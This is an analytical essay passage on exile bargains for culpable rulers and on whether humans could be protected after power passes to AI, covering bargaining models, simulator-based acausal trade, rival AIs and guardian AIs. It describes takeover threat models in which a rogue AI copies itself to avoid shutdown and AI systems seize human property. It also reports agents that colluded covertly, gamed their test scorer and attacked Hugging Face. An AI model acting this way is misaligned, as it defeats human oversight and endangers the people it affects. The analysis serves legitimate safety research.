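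Krcmaric replied that no head of state had ever voluntarily surrendered to an international tribunal. The closest case in Larcom and colleagues' account is that of Bosco Ntaganda, a rebel leader who surrendered in March 2013 when a rival group was trying to kill him. He was in the situation Gilligan described, in which prison is safer than staying.

Krcmaric's main objection is that Gilligan assumed hosts face no penalty for sheltering a culpable leader. Without a penalty, a host that benefits from ending a neighbour's war will offer the ruler exile and has no reason to withdraw the offer. If powerful states can punish the host, however, it gains the benefit as soon as the ruler arrives and is then penalised every year it keeps its promise. The ruler can foresee this, so he may refuse to leave even though the offer is sincere. Nigeria faced this kind of pressure over Taylor. According to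 Krcmaric, President Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria handed Taylor over.

Gilligan considered what effect the ICC would have by itself, and Krcmaric the wider trend towards prosecution, including pressure from Western governments. Both can be right about different hosts. Gilligan's assumption roughly fits Russia, which has little to lose in the West by sheltering Assad, but it does not fit a host that needs American goodwill.

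Prosecution may also shorten a ruler's time in office, an effect that neither model includes. Hashimoto found in *The Power and Politicized Expansion of the International Criminal Court* that a leader's chance of losing office rises greatly after an international court indicts him. If he stays in office, his country loses development money and its economy shrinks. Courts may be more likely to indict leaders whom powerful states have already abandoned, which would exaggerate the effect. But Taylor did lose his remaining foreign support because of his indictment, so a charge can weaken a ruler while making him less willing to leave.

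### Gaddafi, Maduro and Assad

The Security Council referred Libya to the ICC in February 2011, and the court issued a warrant for Gaddafi on 27 June. Philippe Sands, a British lawyer, had warned in The Guardian in May that a warrant would make Gaddafi less willing to give up power. Several states offered Gaddafi refuge, but Krcmaric argues that none could credibly promise to resist the pressure to hand him over. The warrant also gave Gaddafi a reason to distrust the rebels' 3 July offer to let him live in Libya, because the Security Council had ordered the Libyan authorities to cooperate with the court.

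Larcom and colleagues cite an account by the journalist Matthew d'Ancona that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was arranging asylum for Gaddafi in Equatorial Guinea, which is not an ICC member. D'Ancona wrote that Gaddafi was willing to go, but that fighters killed him before he could leave. If this is true, the ICC warrant had not completely closed off exile, though it may have delayed his decision until it was too late. He may also have refused earlier offers because he still expected to win.

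The United States charged Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela with drug trafficking in 2020, and the ICC's prosecutor began investigating alleged crimes against humanity by his government in 2021. According to Reuters, Maduro told President Trump by telephone in November 2025 that he would leave if he and his family received a full legal amnesty, an end to American sanctions and an end to the ICC case. Trump rejected most of these conditions but gave him a week to go to a country of his choice. The New York Times later reported that Maduro refused exile in Turkey in late December. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured him in Caracas and flew him to New York to face trial.

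Maduro made an end to prosecution a condition of leaving, which supports Krcmaric's argument. Trump could have dropped the American charges, but the United States is not an ICC member and could not end the court's investigation. Any host would also have had to resist American pressure if Washington later changed its mind. But fear of prosecution may not have been the only obstacle. Maduro reportedly also wanted his vice-president to run an interim government and sanctions to be lifted from more than a hundred officials, and he may have doubted that the Americans would attack.

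Assad stayed in power for more than thirteen years after the uprising began. The ICC never had jurisdiction over the war, because Syria had not joined the court and Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014. In November 2012 the British prime minister, David Cameron, said he favoured "anything, anything, to get that man out of the country", and that a safe exit could be arranged. Assad stayed, perhaps because he feared prosecution elsewhere, but also because Iran and later Russia gave him a good chance of winning, which made even safe exile unattractive.

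When Assad's army collapsed in 2024, he was responsible for far more deaths than in 2012, but the possibility of a trial did not make him fight to the end. He flew to Russia. Sheikh Hasina had fled Bangladesh four months earlier. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died in the crackdown on the uprising against her, which could put her above Krcmaric's threshold too. The draft's data end in 2010, and with so few culpable leaders in exile, two more cases could noticeably change the ratio. Assad and Hasina both fled to large countries outside the ICC whose governments had supported them, so the threat of prosecution may have less effect on culpable rulers who still have such a patron.

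### Rebel leaders

*The Narrowing Path*, a working paper by Kim, covers 434 leaders of rebel groups, 93 of whom went into exile at least once after their wars began. Rebel leaders are within reach of a hostile government from the start, so prosecution at home can push them into exile. Prosecution abroad makes them more careful about where they go.

Kim found that rebel leaders accused of serious abuses were about one percentage point more likely to flee in any given year if their country's law required it to punish war crimes. The figure rose by about one and a half points when the ICC became heavily involved there. She argues that such a government cannot credibly offer them an amnesty. Rebel leaders not accused of serious abuses showed no similar effect.

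After 1998, culpable rebels tended to avoid countries that had written universal jurisdiction into their laws. Kim notes that France had once attracted many African rebel leaders because they spoke French and had colonial ties to the country. More than twenty rebel commanders have since faced trial abroad under universal jurisdiction, mostly in Europe. In 2008 Belgium, an ICC member, arrested the Congolese rebel leader Jean-Pierre Bemba and sent him to the court.

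The evidence that rebels avoid ICC members is weaker. Kim finds the pattern among leaders whose groups killed more than fifty civilians in a year, but not in her wider category of culpable leaders. She paired each move with every country the rebel might have chosen, which produced 1,665 pairs in the main test. With 187 possible destinations, that suggests the test covers only about nine moves.

A shortage of havens may also lead rebels to make peace. Kim (2026) argues in *The Double Bind of International Justice* that rebels have an incentive to settle when courts abroad are a serious threat but those at home are weak. Kim (2026) found in *Crumbling Safe Havens?* that governments grant more amnesties for serious crimes as the risk of prosecution in possible host countries rises. International justice may thus leave some warlords unpunished at home because they have no safe place of exile.

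### Justice and an early exit

Reed Brody, the lawyer who works with Jammeh's victims, once complained that people who kill 20,000 "get political asylum". Victims can fairly object that an exile deal gives away their claim to justice, often when no one has asked them. Habré's victims did not get a verdict until more than twenty-five years after he fell from power, and Amin's never got one.

The people who will die if a war continues also have a claim, but they cannot press it because nobody yet knows who they are. Larcom and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Michael Scharf that Taylor's departure may have saved tens of thousands of lives. Such numbers are guesses, since the rebels around Monrovia might soon have won anyway. But even a much smaller number would be a strong reason to allow one man a comfortable exile.

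Refusing a deal may also protect people elsewhere by deterring future rulers. The evidence for this is too weak to justify sacrificing lives that a negotiator could save now with reasonable confidence. But a policy of always offering asylum would reward the blackmail that Larcom and colleagues describe. The case for exile is strongest when a ruler can still prolong the killing and his departure would stop it. Taylor met these conditions fairly well in August 2003. Assad did not in December 2024, because he had lost the war and his escape probably saved few lives besides his own.

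Taylor's surrender to a court three years later seems to have given Liberians both his early exit and a trial. But it may have made the next ruler harder to persuade to leave. The ICC treaty allows the Security Council to suspend a case for twelve months and renew the suspension. A ruler who left on those terms would need a new vote every year, and any permanent member could end his protection by vetoing the renewal.

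## Whether anyone outside would remain after power passes to AI

Taylor, Assad and Jammeh could all leave because the people who replaced them governed only one country. Some researchers worry that a transfer of power to AI, in which AI systems rather than humans control the decisive means of force and production, might leave no other country to flee to. Humans would then be in the position of the fallen ruler, with the AI systems as the successor. They would want someone to enforce any promises they had received in return for giving up power, or somewhere to go if they had simply lost.

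### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that no human party could provide either:

1. After a transfer of power to AI, human safety rests on the choices of the AI systems in power.
2. An outsider can protect people only by sheltering them or by guaranteeing a deal.
3. Shelter and guarantees both need a party that those systems cannot overpower.
4. If the systems' power is worldwide, no human party meets that condition.
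5. So no human party could protect humanity.

The conclusion follows only if AI power is worldwide. It doesn't imply that anyone will be harmed, since the systems might treat people well for reasons of their own. The sceptic argues that people would have nobody to turn to if the systems treated them badly.

Once power passed to AI systems, human safety would, almost by definition, depend on the systems' choices. Humans may have shaped those choices beforehand, for example by training the systems to care about people, and this might matter more than any outsider, but it would still work through what the systems chose to do. The claim is doubtful only during the transition, while humans can still do the systems serious damage.

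Shelter and guarantees also seem to be the only kinds of help an outsider can offer, as long as guarantees include rewards. If an outsider rewards the systems for leaving humans alone, and stops if they don't, the systems would lose something by harming humans. An outsider might instead change what the systems want, but anyone who could do that against their will would in effect have power over them.

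A protector does not have to be impossible to overpower. A small state with nuclear weapons can deter a large one that could destroy it, because it only has to ensure that the attacker would lose more than it gained. Haile Selassie's promise helped to protect returning rebels in Sudan without an Ethiopian army to enforce it. The sceptic needs a weaker claim, that AI systems in power could overpower any human protector and gain more than they lost. Whether that is true depends on how much they want from humans and how much a fight would harm them.

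### Goldstein's bargaining model

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) analyzes the losses from a fight using a standard model of why states go to war. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, one side wins the whole pot with probability *p*, but the war destroys a share *d* of it. That side can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and its opponent can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot, so some peaceful division is better for both. If the chances are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and both should prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4.

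Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger systems, which he compares to people stepping on anthills, because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in power grows. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the AI side had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed a thousandth of what was at stake, it would concede at most about 1.1 per cent of the total to avoid fighting. If it were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, it would concede nothing.

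Goldstein expects bargains between humans and AIs to fail more often than bargains between states, even when the two sides are nearly equal in power. They may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. The AI side will also probably be much stronger later and could then demand new terms, which is the same commitment problem that keeps rulers from leaving office.

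Suppose humans and the AI side divide a pot worth 100 now and another worth 100 later. A war now would settle who gets both and destroy a fifth of each. If humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 0.8 × 160 = 128 to them. The AI side could offer them the entire first pot to keep the peace. But if humans' chance of winning later falls to 10 per cent, the AI side will then need to leave them only the 0.1 × 80 = 8 they could expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 108 to humans, and they do better to attack now.

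Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans the first pot and 30 from the second. Humans would get 130, and the AI side would get 70 instead of the 32 it could expect from war now. But when the 30 came due, the AI side could offer 8 and keep the other 22. An outside guarantor could save the deal by threatening to make the AI side lose more than 22 if it did this. Britain played this role in Zimbabwe.

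Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a shift: AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may speed up their own development. He considers sudden gains especially dangerous because rational rivals can sometimes keep renegotiating when power shifts gradually. Some bargains would also shift power by themselves. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system, just as sending his soldiers home weakens a ruler.

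Goldstein proposes no third party to enforce a bargain between humans and AI systems. His remedies mostly change the two sides or the relations between them, for example by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, trading with AI systems, or giving them rights in democratic states. His closest proposal to outside enforcement is that the international community could commit to intervening against an AI revolution in a weak state. States that still had most of the world's force would be promising to prevent a transfer of power, and their promise would not help humans if the revolution had already succeeded everywhere.

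### If some governments stay human

Power might pass to AI systems in one country while people still governed others. Human outsiders would then remain, so the sceptical argument would not apply, at least for a time.

How long such governments could matter depends partly on growth. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers a country that leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. If growth keeps accelerating, the leader can keep pulling further ahead. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the piece, he concludes that the leader could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to. He was writing about countries in general, but the same arithmetic would apply to a country run by AI systems.

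If that country started with a fifth of world output and doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would match everyone else combined after about two years and produce 99 per cent of world output after about nine. Amin needed protection for twenty-four years. A patient AI successor could keep its promises while human-led states were strong enough to punish it, and break them once they no longer were.

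Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. A human-led state could threaten to do either. An embargo would hurt an AI-run country while it still imported chips, machinery or raw materials, and an attack would hurt it while its power stations and data centres were vulnerable to missiles. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion of publishing "price lists" for military acts. For each human city they attacked, the AI systems might lose a corresponding computing cluster.

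The clusters may stand in the same cities as the people the guarantor is trying to protect. Goldstein points out that there may be no way to attack the systems without killing huge numbers of civilians. A guarantor would therefore have to threaten the people it is trying to protect along with the AI systems, which might reasonably doubt that it would carry out the threat.

AI systems could also spread beyond the reach of missiles. Current models already run in several data centres at once, and a rogue system facing a possible shutdown would quickly copy itself to any other servers it could reach, according to Vox. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examined three responses to a system that had spread worldwide: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics over a wide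 area, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. In principle, a single state could use any of them quickly. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable and all risked catastrophic side effects.

These results apply less directly to systems that govern one country and depend on factories there. But if those systems expected an attack, they would have good reason to copy themselves abroad first. A guarantor would then also have to work out who had broken the deal. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing the American president's security advisers faced a global cyberattack and learned only later that it came from uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. Identifying the attacker proved central to shaping an international response.

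A human-led state would probably need its own AI systems to keep up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter fast-changing enemy forces that use AI. Humans would still govern such a state, with AI as a powerful tool, if officials could check what their systems were doing and overrule them. If officials could only approve whatever the systems recommended, power would have passed to AI there too, and any protection the state offered would come from AI systems.

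Some researchers think a state could defend itself even against much more capable AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an optimistic RAND paper about designing safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. If such safeguards worked, the sceptic would be wrong that no human party could withstand AI systems that held power everywhere else. But the state would mostly protect people inside its own borders. It could shelter refugees who reached it, though hardly billions, and its defences alone would not let it punish the AI systems for mistreating those left behind.

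The human-led state would also have to want to help. Togo apparently gave up Damiba to please a neighbour, and a government whose AI-run neighbour produced most of the world's goods would be much more tempted to do the same. It might decide that its own citizens were safer if it did not ask what was happening across the border.

### Refuges

People might also seek safety somewhere remote, such as an island, a polar base or a settlement in space. They would have no host that could refuse to hand them over, so their safety would depend on whether the AI systems could reach them.

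Goldstein cites the economist Kenneth Boulding's observation that an aggressor grows weaker the further it is from home, which has often made distant conquest harder and helps keep the peace between countries on different continents. He sees no obvious equivalent between humans and AI systems, which may have computers all over the world and no home territory. He suggests giving AI systems a country of their own, perhaps Antarctica, because any war might then centre on its borders, which could help keep it limited. However, humans would lose one of the most remote places on Earth.

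Growing its own food and generating its own power would protect a refuge from the collapse of trade and government, but not from a drone attack. Self-sufficiency may also make a refuge easier to find, because a community that can make its own medicines and replace its own machinery needs many people, a lot of energy and some industry. A smaller community would be easier to hide but would depend on stores that eventually run out. A ship that left the solar system early and fast enough might stay out of reach, but nobody can build one that would keep people alive.

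Remoteness could still save lives during a takeover. David Matolcsi, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks an AI system rushing to take over might use weapons of mass destruction against the United States if this helped it win, but would probably not bother to attack Papua New Guinea. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) considers it plausible that the most efficient way to turn the Earth into a factory for space probes afterwards would leave it uninhabitable. People on a Pacific island would then be no safer than people in New York. If the AI systems left the island alone because they had no use for it, its people would be safe because of the systems' choice, as the sceptic claims.

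### Matolcsi's simulators

Matolcsi's main proposal is a protector that no AI system on Earth could attack. Suppose that somewhere a civilisation much like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, then settles a large part of the universe. It could use a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough that a young AI system that had just taken over could not tell whether its own world was real.

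If the AI system seized power in the simulation, the simulators would watch what it did. To earn their approval, it would have to stop anyone from building other dangerous AI, leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, and change its own code so that it could never harm them. It would have to make this change before it became smart enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed the humans, it could expect at most a computer to run on.

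An AI system that took over our world could work this out and conclude that it might be in such a simulation. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in one. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses it one planet, the Earth, if it is not. If it values planets equally, it should spare humans when 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above one in eleven. The simulators can influence a more sceptical system by offering more. If *q* were one in a thousand, they would have to promise about a thousand planets.

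Matolcsi sees this as a trade in which people in worlds where things went well give up planets to save people in worlds where they did not, and he does not think it would trick the AI system. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because the two sides can never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. He accepts that someone who only wants to maximize happiness in the universe would reject it, since it gives up several planets to save one. He would make the trade anyway, because he does not want his friends and their children to die.

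Matolcsi also lists ways the plan could fail. The AI system might ignore arguments about simulations, or think of so many possible simulators that it could not guess what they wanted. It might want something so terrible that no decent simulator would provide it. It might also lose more than a planet by sparing humans, if protecting them delayed its expansion into space. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks the simulators could compensate the AI for that loss.

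Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post. Another earlier version, Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), addresses a future AI directly and gives reasons why exterminating humanity would not be in its interest.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns AI could kill everyone, replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He thought the simulations added nothing. An AI system that cares about the universe outside its own experience would decide based only on how much it gets for sparing humans, however many copies of it someone runs. One that cares about the experiences of its copies would treat the plan as a threat, and he expects a sensible system to ignore threats. In his view, only an offer of something in return could persuade an AI to spare humans, so the plan depends on whether anyone could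 offer enough.

Soares doubted that other versions of humanity could help. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so humans may have built AI safely in some branches. But Soares thought a civilisation that fails is probably nowhere near success. If success had required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to go the other way, the surviving branches would make up only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total. Even if they spent everything they had, they could not buy a single star for the rest.

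Matolcsi replied that the branches could have separated much earlier, when small accidents changed who was born and who came to power. Soares agreed that this made success in some branches far more likely. But those survivors would also have many more doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. They would also be competing with other buyers, including AI systems that wanted something other than human survival.

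Soares thinks an AI system might kill everyone but keep records of human minds to sell to any aliens it later met. Some aliens might buy the records out of kindness and give the recorded people good lives, but others might have purposes those people would hate. He therefore expects any such future to be strange rather than nice. The buyers would resemble a state that took in a deposed ruler's family after his execution.

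The two men then tried to agree on the terms of a bet, and Soares changed his mind on one point. He had argued that simulators could never know which AI systems really existed, so they would waste most of their payments on imaginary ones. Matolcsi persuaded him that the simulators could wait until a real species nearby was about to launch a dangerous AI system and use that as their sample. Soares still thought the plan amounted to a sale to aliens, but conceded that a meaningful share of the buyers might be keeping to a bargain rather than just acting on a whim.

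Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that people today cannot bind their descendants to give up planets, and that descendants who are safe and rich may see no reason to do so for strangers. Any ruler considering exile would recognise this problem. Alexey Turchin, who had written the message to future AI, replied that a young AI system would not know whether the descendants would give up the planets and might put the chance at 50 per cent. That would raise the threshold for *q* only from one in eleven to one in six.

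But 50 per cent is a guess about beings nobody has observed, and so is any value for *q*. Britain showed that it meant to act by sending soldiers to Zimbabwe, and Saudi Arabia could send its intelligence chief to meet Sharif's plane. Matolcsi's simulators cannot give any such sign, because the plan works only while they stay hidden. An AI system deciding whether to spare humanity would therefore have mainly its own reasoning and some internet forum posts as evidence of its guarantor.

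## Other AI systems as guarantors of human safety

If the sceptical argument succeeds, it rules out only human protectors. Power might pass to several AI systems with different goals, and some of them might punish any that harmed humans. Or humans might build a guardian AI system before the transfer to protect people afterwards. Either way, the guarantor would be about as strong as the systems it had to restrain, which no human party could be.

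### Why an AI system might defend human property

Punishing another AI system would take resources and might be dangerous, so a system would need a reason to do it. Some systems might care about people. For those that don't, the strongest motive anyone has suggested comes from trade. Systems that trade with one another want secure property and reliable contracts. If one of them seized what humans owned and nobody objected, the others would learn that anyone stronger could take their property too. Each might oppose the seizure to protect its own holdings.

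Suppose five AI systems each own 19.8 per cent of the world's wealth and humans own the remaining 1 per cent. If the systems seized the human share and split it equally, each would gain 0.2 per cent of the world's wealth. But each would also set a precedent that the others could use against it. If the seizure raised a system's risk of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point, that system would expect to lose more than it gained. On this reasoning, humans are safer if they own little, because the gain from taking it would hardly justify the risk.

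Two works each supply a different part of this argument. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They model humanity and one AI system as two players who can each attack or hold back. If both attack, each scores 1,000. If only one attacks, it scores 5,000 and the other scores zero. If neither attacks, each scores 3,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

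A court can enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine, but a contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized, which it couldn't have done if it had destroyed its trading partner.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But a player who discounts heavily enough will never reach 5,000 through trade. With their payoffs, even endless trade is worth more than an attack only if the player discounts each trade by less than 0.06 per cent relative to the one before. That condition is easy to meet if the two sides trade every hour, but very hard if they trade once a year.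 Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because neither side wants to hold back while the other strikes.

Salib and Goldstein's model gives an AI system a reason to spare the people it trades with, but includes no other AI system that might defend them. It also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because its computing time is worth more when spent on primes. If it were short of energy instead, keeping people alive would use up what it lacked, and it would do better to let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain an arbitrarily powerful system.

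Their point about courts suggests how rival AI systems could help protect humans. A promise of peace between humans and a single AI system is unenforceable because no one who could enforce it would survive if the system broke it. If several AI systems held power and one attacked humans, a court run by the others would survive and could punish the attacker. The prospect of punishment might deter the attack.

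The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to the precedent argument in *Prefer Law to Values*. He compares people in a world of vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property, even if those neighbours don't share their values. If the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on what they own. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, his would still hold if human labour became worthless.

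Hanson argues in this essay that a law shared by robots and humans would be enough to protect people, and that people should work to create and preserve it, but he doesn't show that the robots would choose to share it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay by a doubter whom Hanson partly won over, starts from the worry that a stronger party would gain by taking someone's property whenever it is worth more than what the taker would lose by seizing it, including whatever the owner would have produced with it. Retirees produce very little, so they are safe only if seizing their property would bring the taker other large losses. The precedent argument is, in effect, that it would, because a thief would also alarm every other owner.

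A commenter on Hanson's essay objected that a single dominant power would not obey such a law, since elites have usually cheated when nobody could stop them. The commenter thought the law might work if many AI systems competed with one another.

Salib and Goldstein give two historical examples, in a footnote, of what happens to people whose rights are insecure. Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his debts to them came due. In Portugal, the Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and took all their assets. According to the historian Pieter Emmer, whom they quote, foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

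The Portuguese case supports the precedent argument in one respect, since the seizures frightened traders who were not targets. But the foreign merchants responded by protecting their own money, and nothing in the account suggests that they tried to rescue anyone. In England, the king's robbery of the Jews did not make other people's property worthless. In Portugal, the foreign merchants were alarmed because they had lent money to the victims. Humans might therefore be somewhat safer if AI systems had a direct stake in human property, for example as lenders or business partners.

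### How AI systems could leave humans out

The precedent argument works only if AI systems think that what happens to human property could happen to theirs. They could instead adopt a rule that protects only AI systems' property. People have long lived under a similar rule, respecting one another's property while doing much as they like with animals. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people won't make even small sacrifices to spare animals great suffering.

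They also give the more encouraging example of foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship, who have secure property and contracts in the United States although they lack some or all political rights. Taxing them so heavily that these rights became worthless would destroy the benefits of trading with them. But many also have a government at home that might retaliate, and they have goods or labour that Americans want, whereas humans might have neither after a transfer of power.

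AI systems may also need precedents less than human traders do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, considers systems that can make credible commitments that humans cannot. Each system chooses a program to bargain for it, such as one that accepts no less than half of a disputed resource and otherwise fights. Bargaining starts once each knows which program the other has committed to. Foreign merchants in Lisbon had to judge the Inquisition by its past conduct. A system that could inspect another's commitment to respect its property would have little need to watch how that system treated humans, and that commitment might not cover humans.

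Two AI systems that might have restrained each other could also agree to divide human property between them. In the bargaining model, they can split a contested resource, and human property could be one. The model's examples include bargaining over the specification of a successor that both sides train together. If that successor replaced them both, no rival would be left to punish it.

The model doesn't show that AI systems would treat humans in this way. It covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, which the precedent argument relies on. With many systems, the rest might stop trusting a pair that robbed humans. In the model, bargaining can also fail because each side has locked in a demand that the other can't accept. If the two then fought, the war could kill people who had no part in the dispute.

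Systems that wanted to uphold the rule might still leave the work to others. Suppose punishing an offender takes 5 units of resources, and secure property is worth 3 units to each of five systems. Together they would gain 15 units, but none would spend 5 units alone to gain 3. They could each contribute 1 unit instead, but this requires reliable cooperation. Being able to cooperate would make them better guarantors if they wanted to protect humans, but it would also make them more dangerous if they didn't.

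### Five systems and one decision

Having several possible defenders helps only if they don't always decide alike. If five systems are each 50 per cent likely to defend humans, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.5⁵). If all five always decide alike, the chance is only 50 per cent, the same as with a single system.

One defender may also not be enough. If the other systems join the attack or supply the attacker, a lone defender may lose, or may expect to lose and stay out. The table shows how the chance of a successful defence changes with the number of defenders needed.

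| Defenders needed | Chance if the five decide independently | Chance if they all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 50% |

Independence helps if one or two defenders are enough, makes no difference if three are needed, and hurts if more are needed. Anyone trying to improve the odds would therefore need to know how strong the attackers would be before deciding whether to make the systems more varied.

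The systems would probably not decide independently, because developers use similar methods and data, and several of the systems might be copies of the same model. Capable systems should also all recognise whether the precedent argument, that defending humans protects their own property, is sound. The 50 per cent in the example then mostly reflects human uncertainty about the argument, and adding more systems does little to reduce it.

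METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during tests in July 2026 had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode provides very little evidence about whether rival AI systems would defend humans, because all the agents belonged to one company and many had the same narrow aim of tricking the program that scored their tests. At most, it is a reason not to assume that systems will act independently just because their developers meant to keep them apart.

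### A guardian built before the transfer

Humans might prefer not to rely on the motives of whichever AI systems come to rule. While humans still control AI development, they could build a guardian AI and give it the means to punish any system that later harms people.

A guardian AI would have to remain loyal after humans had lost the power to correct it. If developers knew how to build such a system, they could use the same methods to build AI rulers that treated people well, and no guardian would be needed. Otherwise, they would be adding one more powerful system that might turn against humans, and they would have no better reason to trust a second guardian built to watch the first.

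A commenter on Hanson's essay raised a similar problem about law. If people can build robots that value obeying the law, the commenter saw no reason not to give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, explains why those other values would be worth adding. People gain a lot from trading with a world economy, but they would gain far more from one that wanted above all to please them. Likewise, people would be much better off with rulers that cared about them than with indifferent rulers restrained by a guardian.

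The objection assumes that the same people would build both the guardian and the rulers. A guardian would make sense if one careful developer knew how to make a trustworthy system but could not control what its competitors released. However, the guardian would have to resist systems built with fewer precautions and perhaps with far more computing power. If it became strong enough to overrule all of them, it would hold power itself, and human safety would depend on its choices.

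Another reply is that a guardian has a narrower task than a ruler. A ruler has to make countless decisions about how people live, many in situations its developers never imagined. A guardian only has to recognise and respond to a few serious violations, and developers could specify and test that task more thoroughly. Salib and Goldstein suggest an extreme version, a "dead-hand" system that humans could trigger in an emergency to cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. This might hurt AI systems badly while only modestly disrupting human life, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

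A device like this needs almost no judgement, so nobody has to trust its values. It doesn't have to be perfectly reliable either, because even an uncertain penalty can deter if it is heavy.

But Salib and Goldstein had in mind systems that humans could still hurt. Systems already in power could spend years finding and disabling the device, or could build new factories beyond its reach. To stop them, a guardian would need to be good at espionage, science and war, so its abilities would have to be broad even if its task was narrow. A narrow task also leaves gaps, because a guardian that responded to massacres might do nothing if the ruling systems slowly reduced the food supply or discouraged people from having children.

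Building several guardians would reduce dependence on any one of them. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of being trustworthy and their faults are unrelated. With three guardians, the chance that at least one is trustworthy is 97 per cent, but the chance that at least one is not is 66 per cent, and that one may be dangerous. Developers could prevent any guardian from using force unless a second agreed. The chance that at least two of the three are trustworthy is 78 per cent, only a little better than the 70 per cent for a single guardian. If one mistake in the training method would spoil all three, they are no safer than one.

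The most promising reply is that humans might check a guardian's commitment without trusting its builders. They might verify one simple promise even if they could not understand the rest of the system. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions interpretability tools, which partly reveal how an AI system works inside, as one way to make commitments verifiable. Another possibility is to write bargaining rules into a specification that outsiders can audit. However, the post describes AI systems checking each other, and for simplicity it assumes that all their commitments are fully credible.

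If humans could check a guardian in this way, they could ask to check the future rulers too, and demand the same promise from them. A guardian would still be useful against systems whose builders refused an inspection. People would have to do the checking before the transfer, because afterwards they would probably depend on AI systems to tell them whether the guardian was still keeping its promise.

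### Keeping a promise for a million years

Humanity would need protection for as long as there were humans, and no human institution has kept a promise for anything like that long.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum summary of *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values perfectly, far into the future, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

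Finnveden and colleagues examine sources of instability that include foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Foreign pressure and a change of leader helped end Honecker's protection in Moscow. An AI institution need not die of old age, and with digital error correction it could copy its founding text for millions of years with hardly any chance of a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones. It also suggests that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding commitments with no end date.

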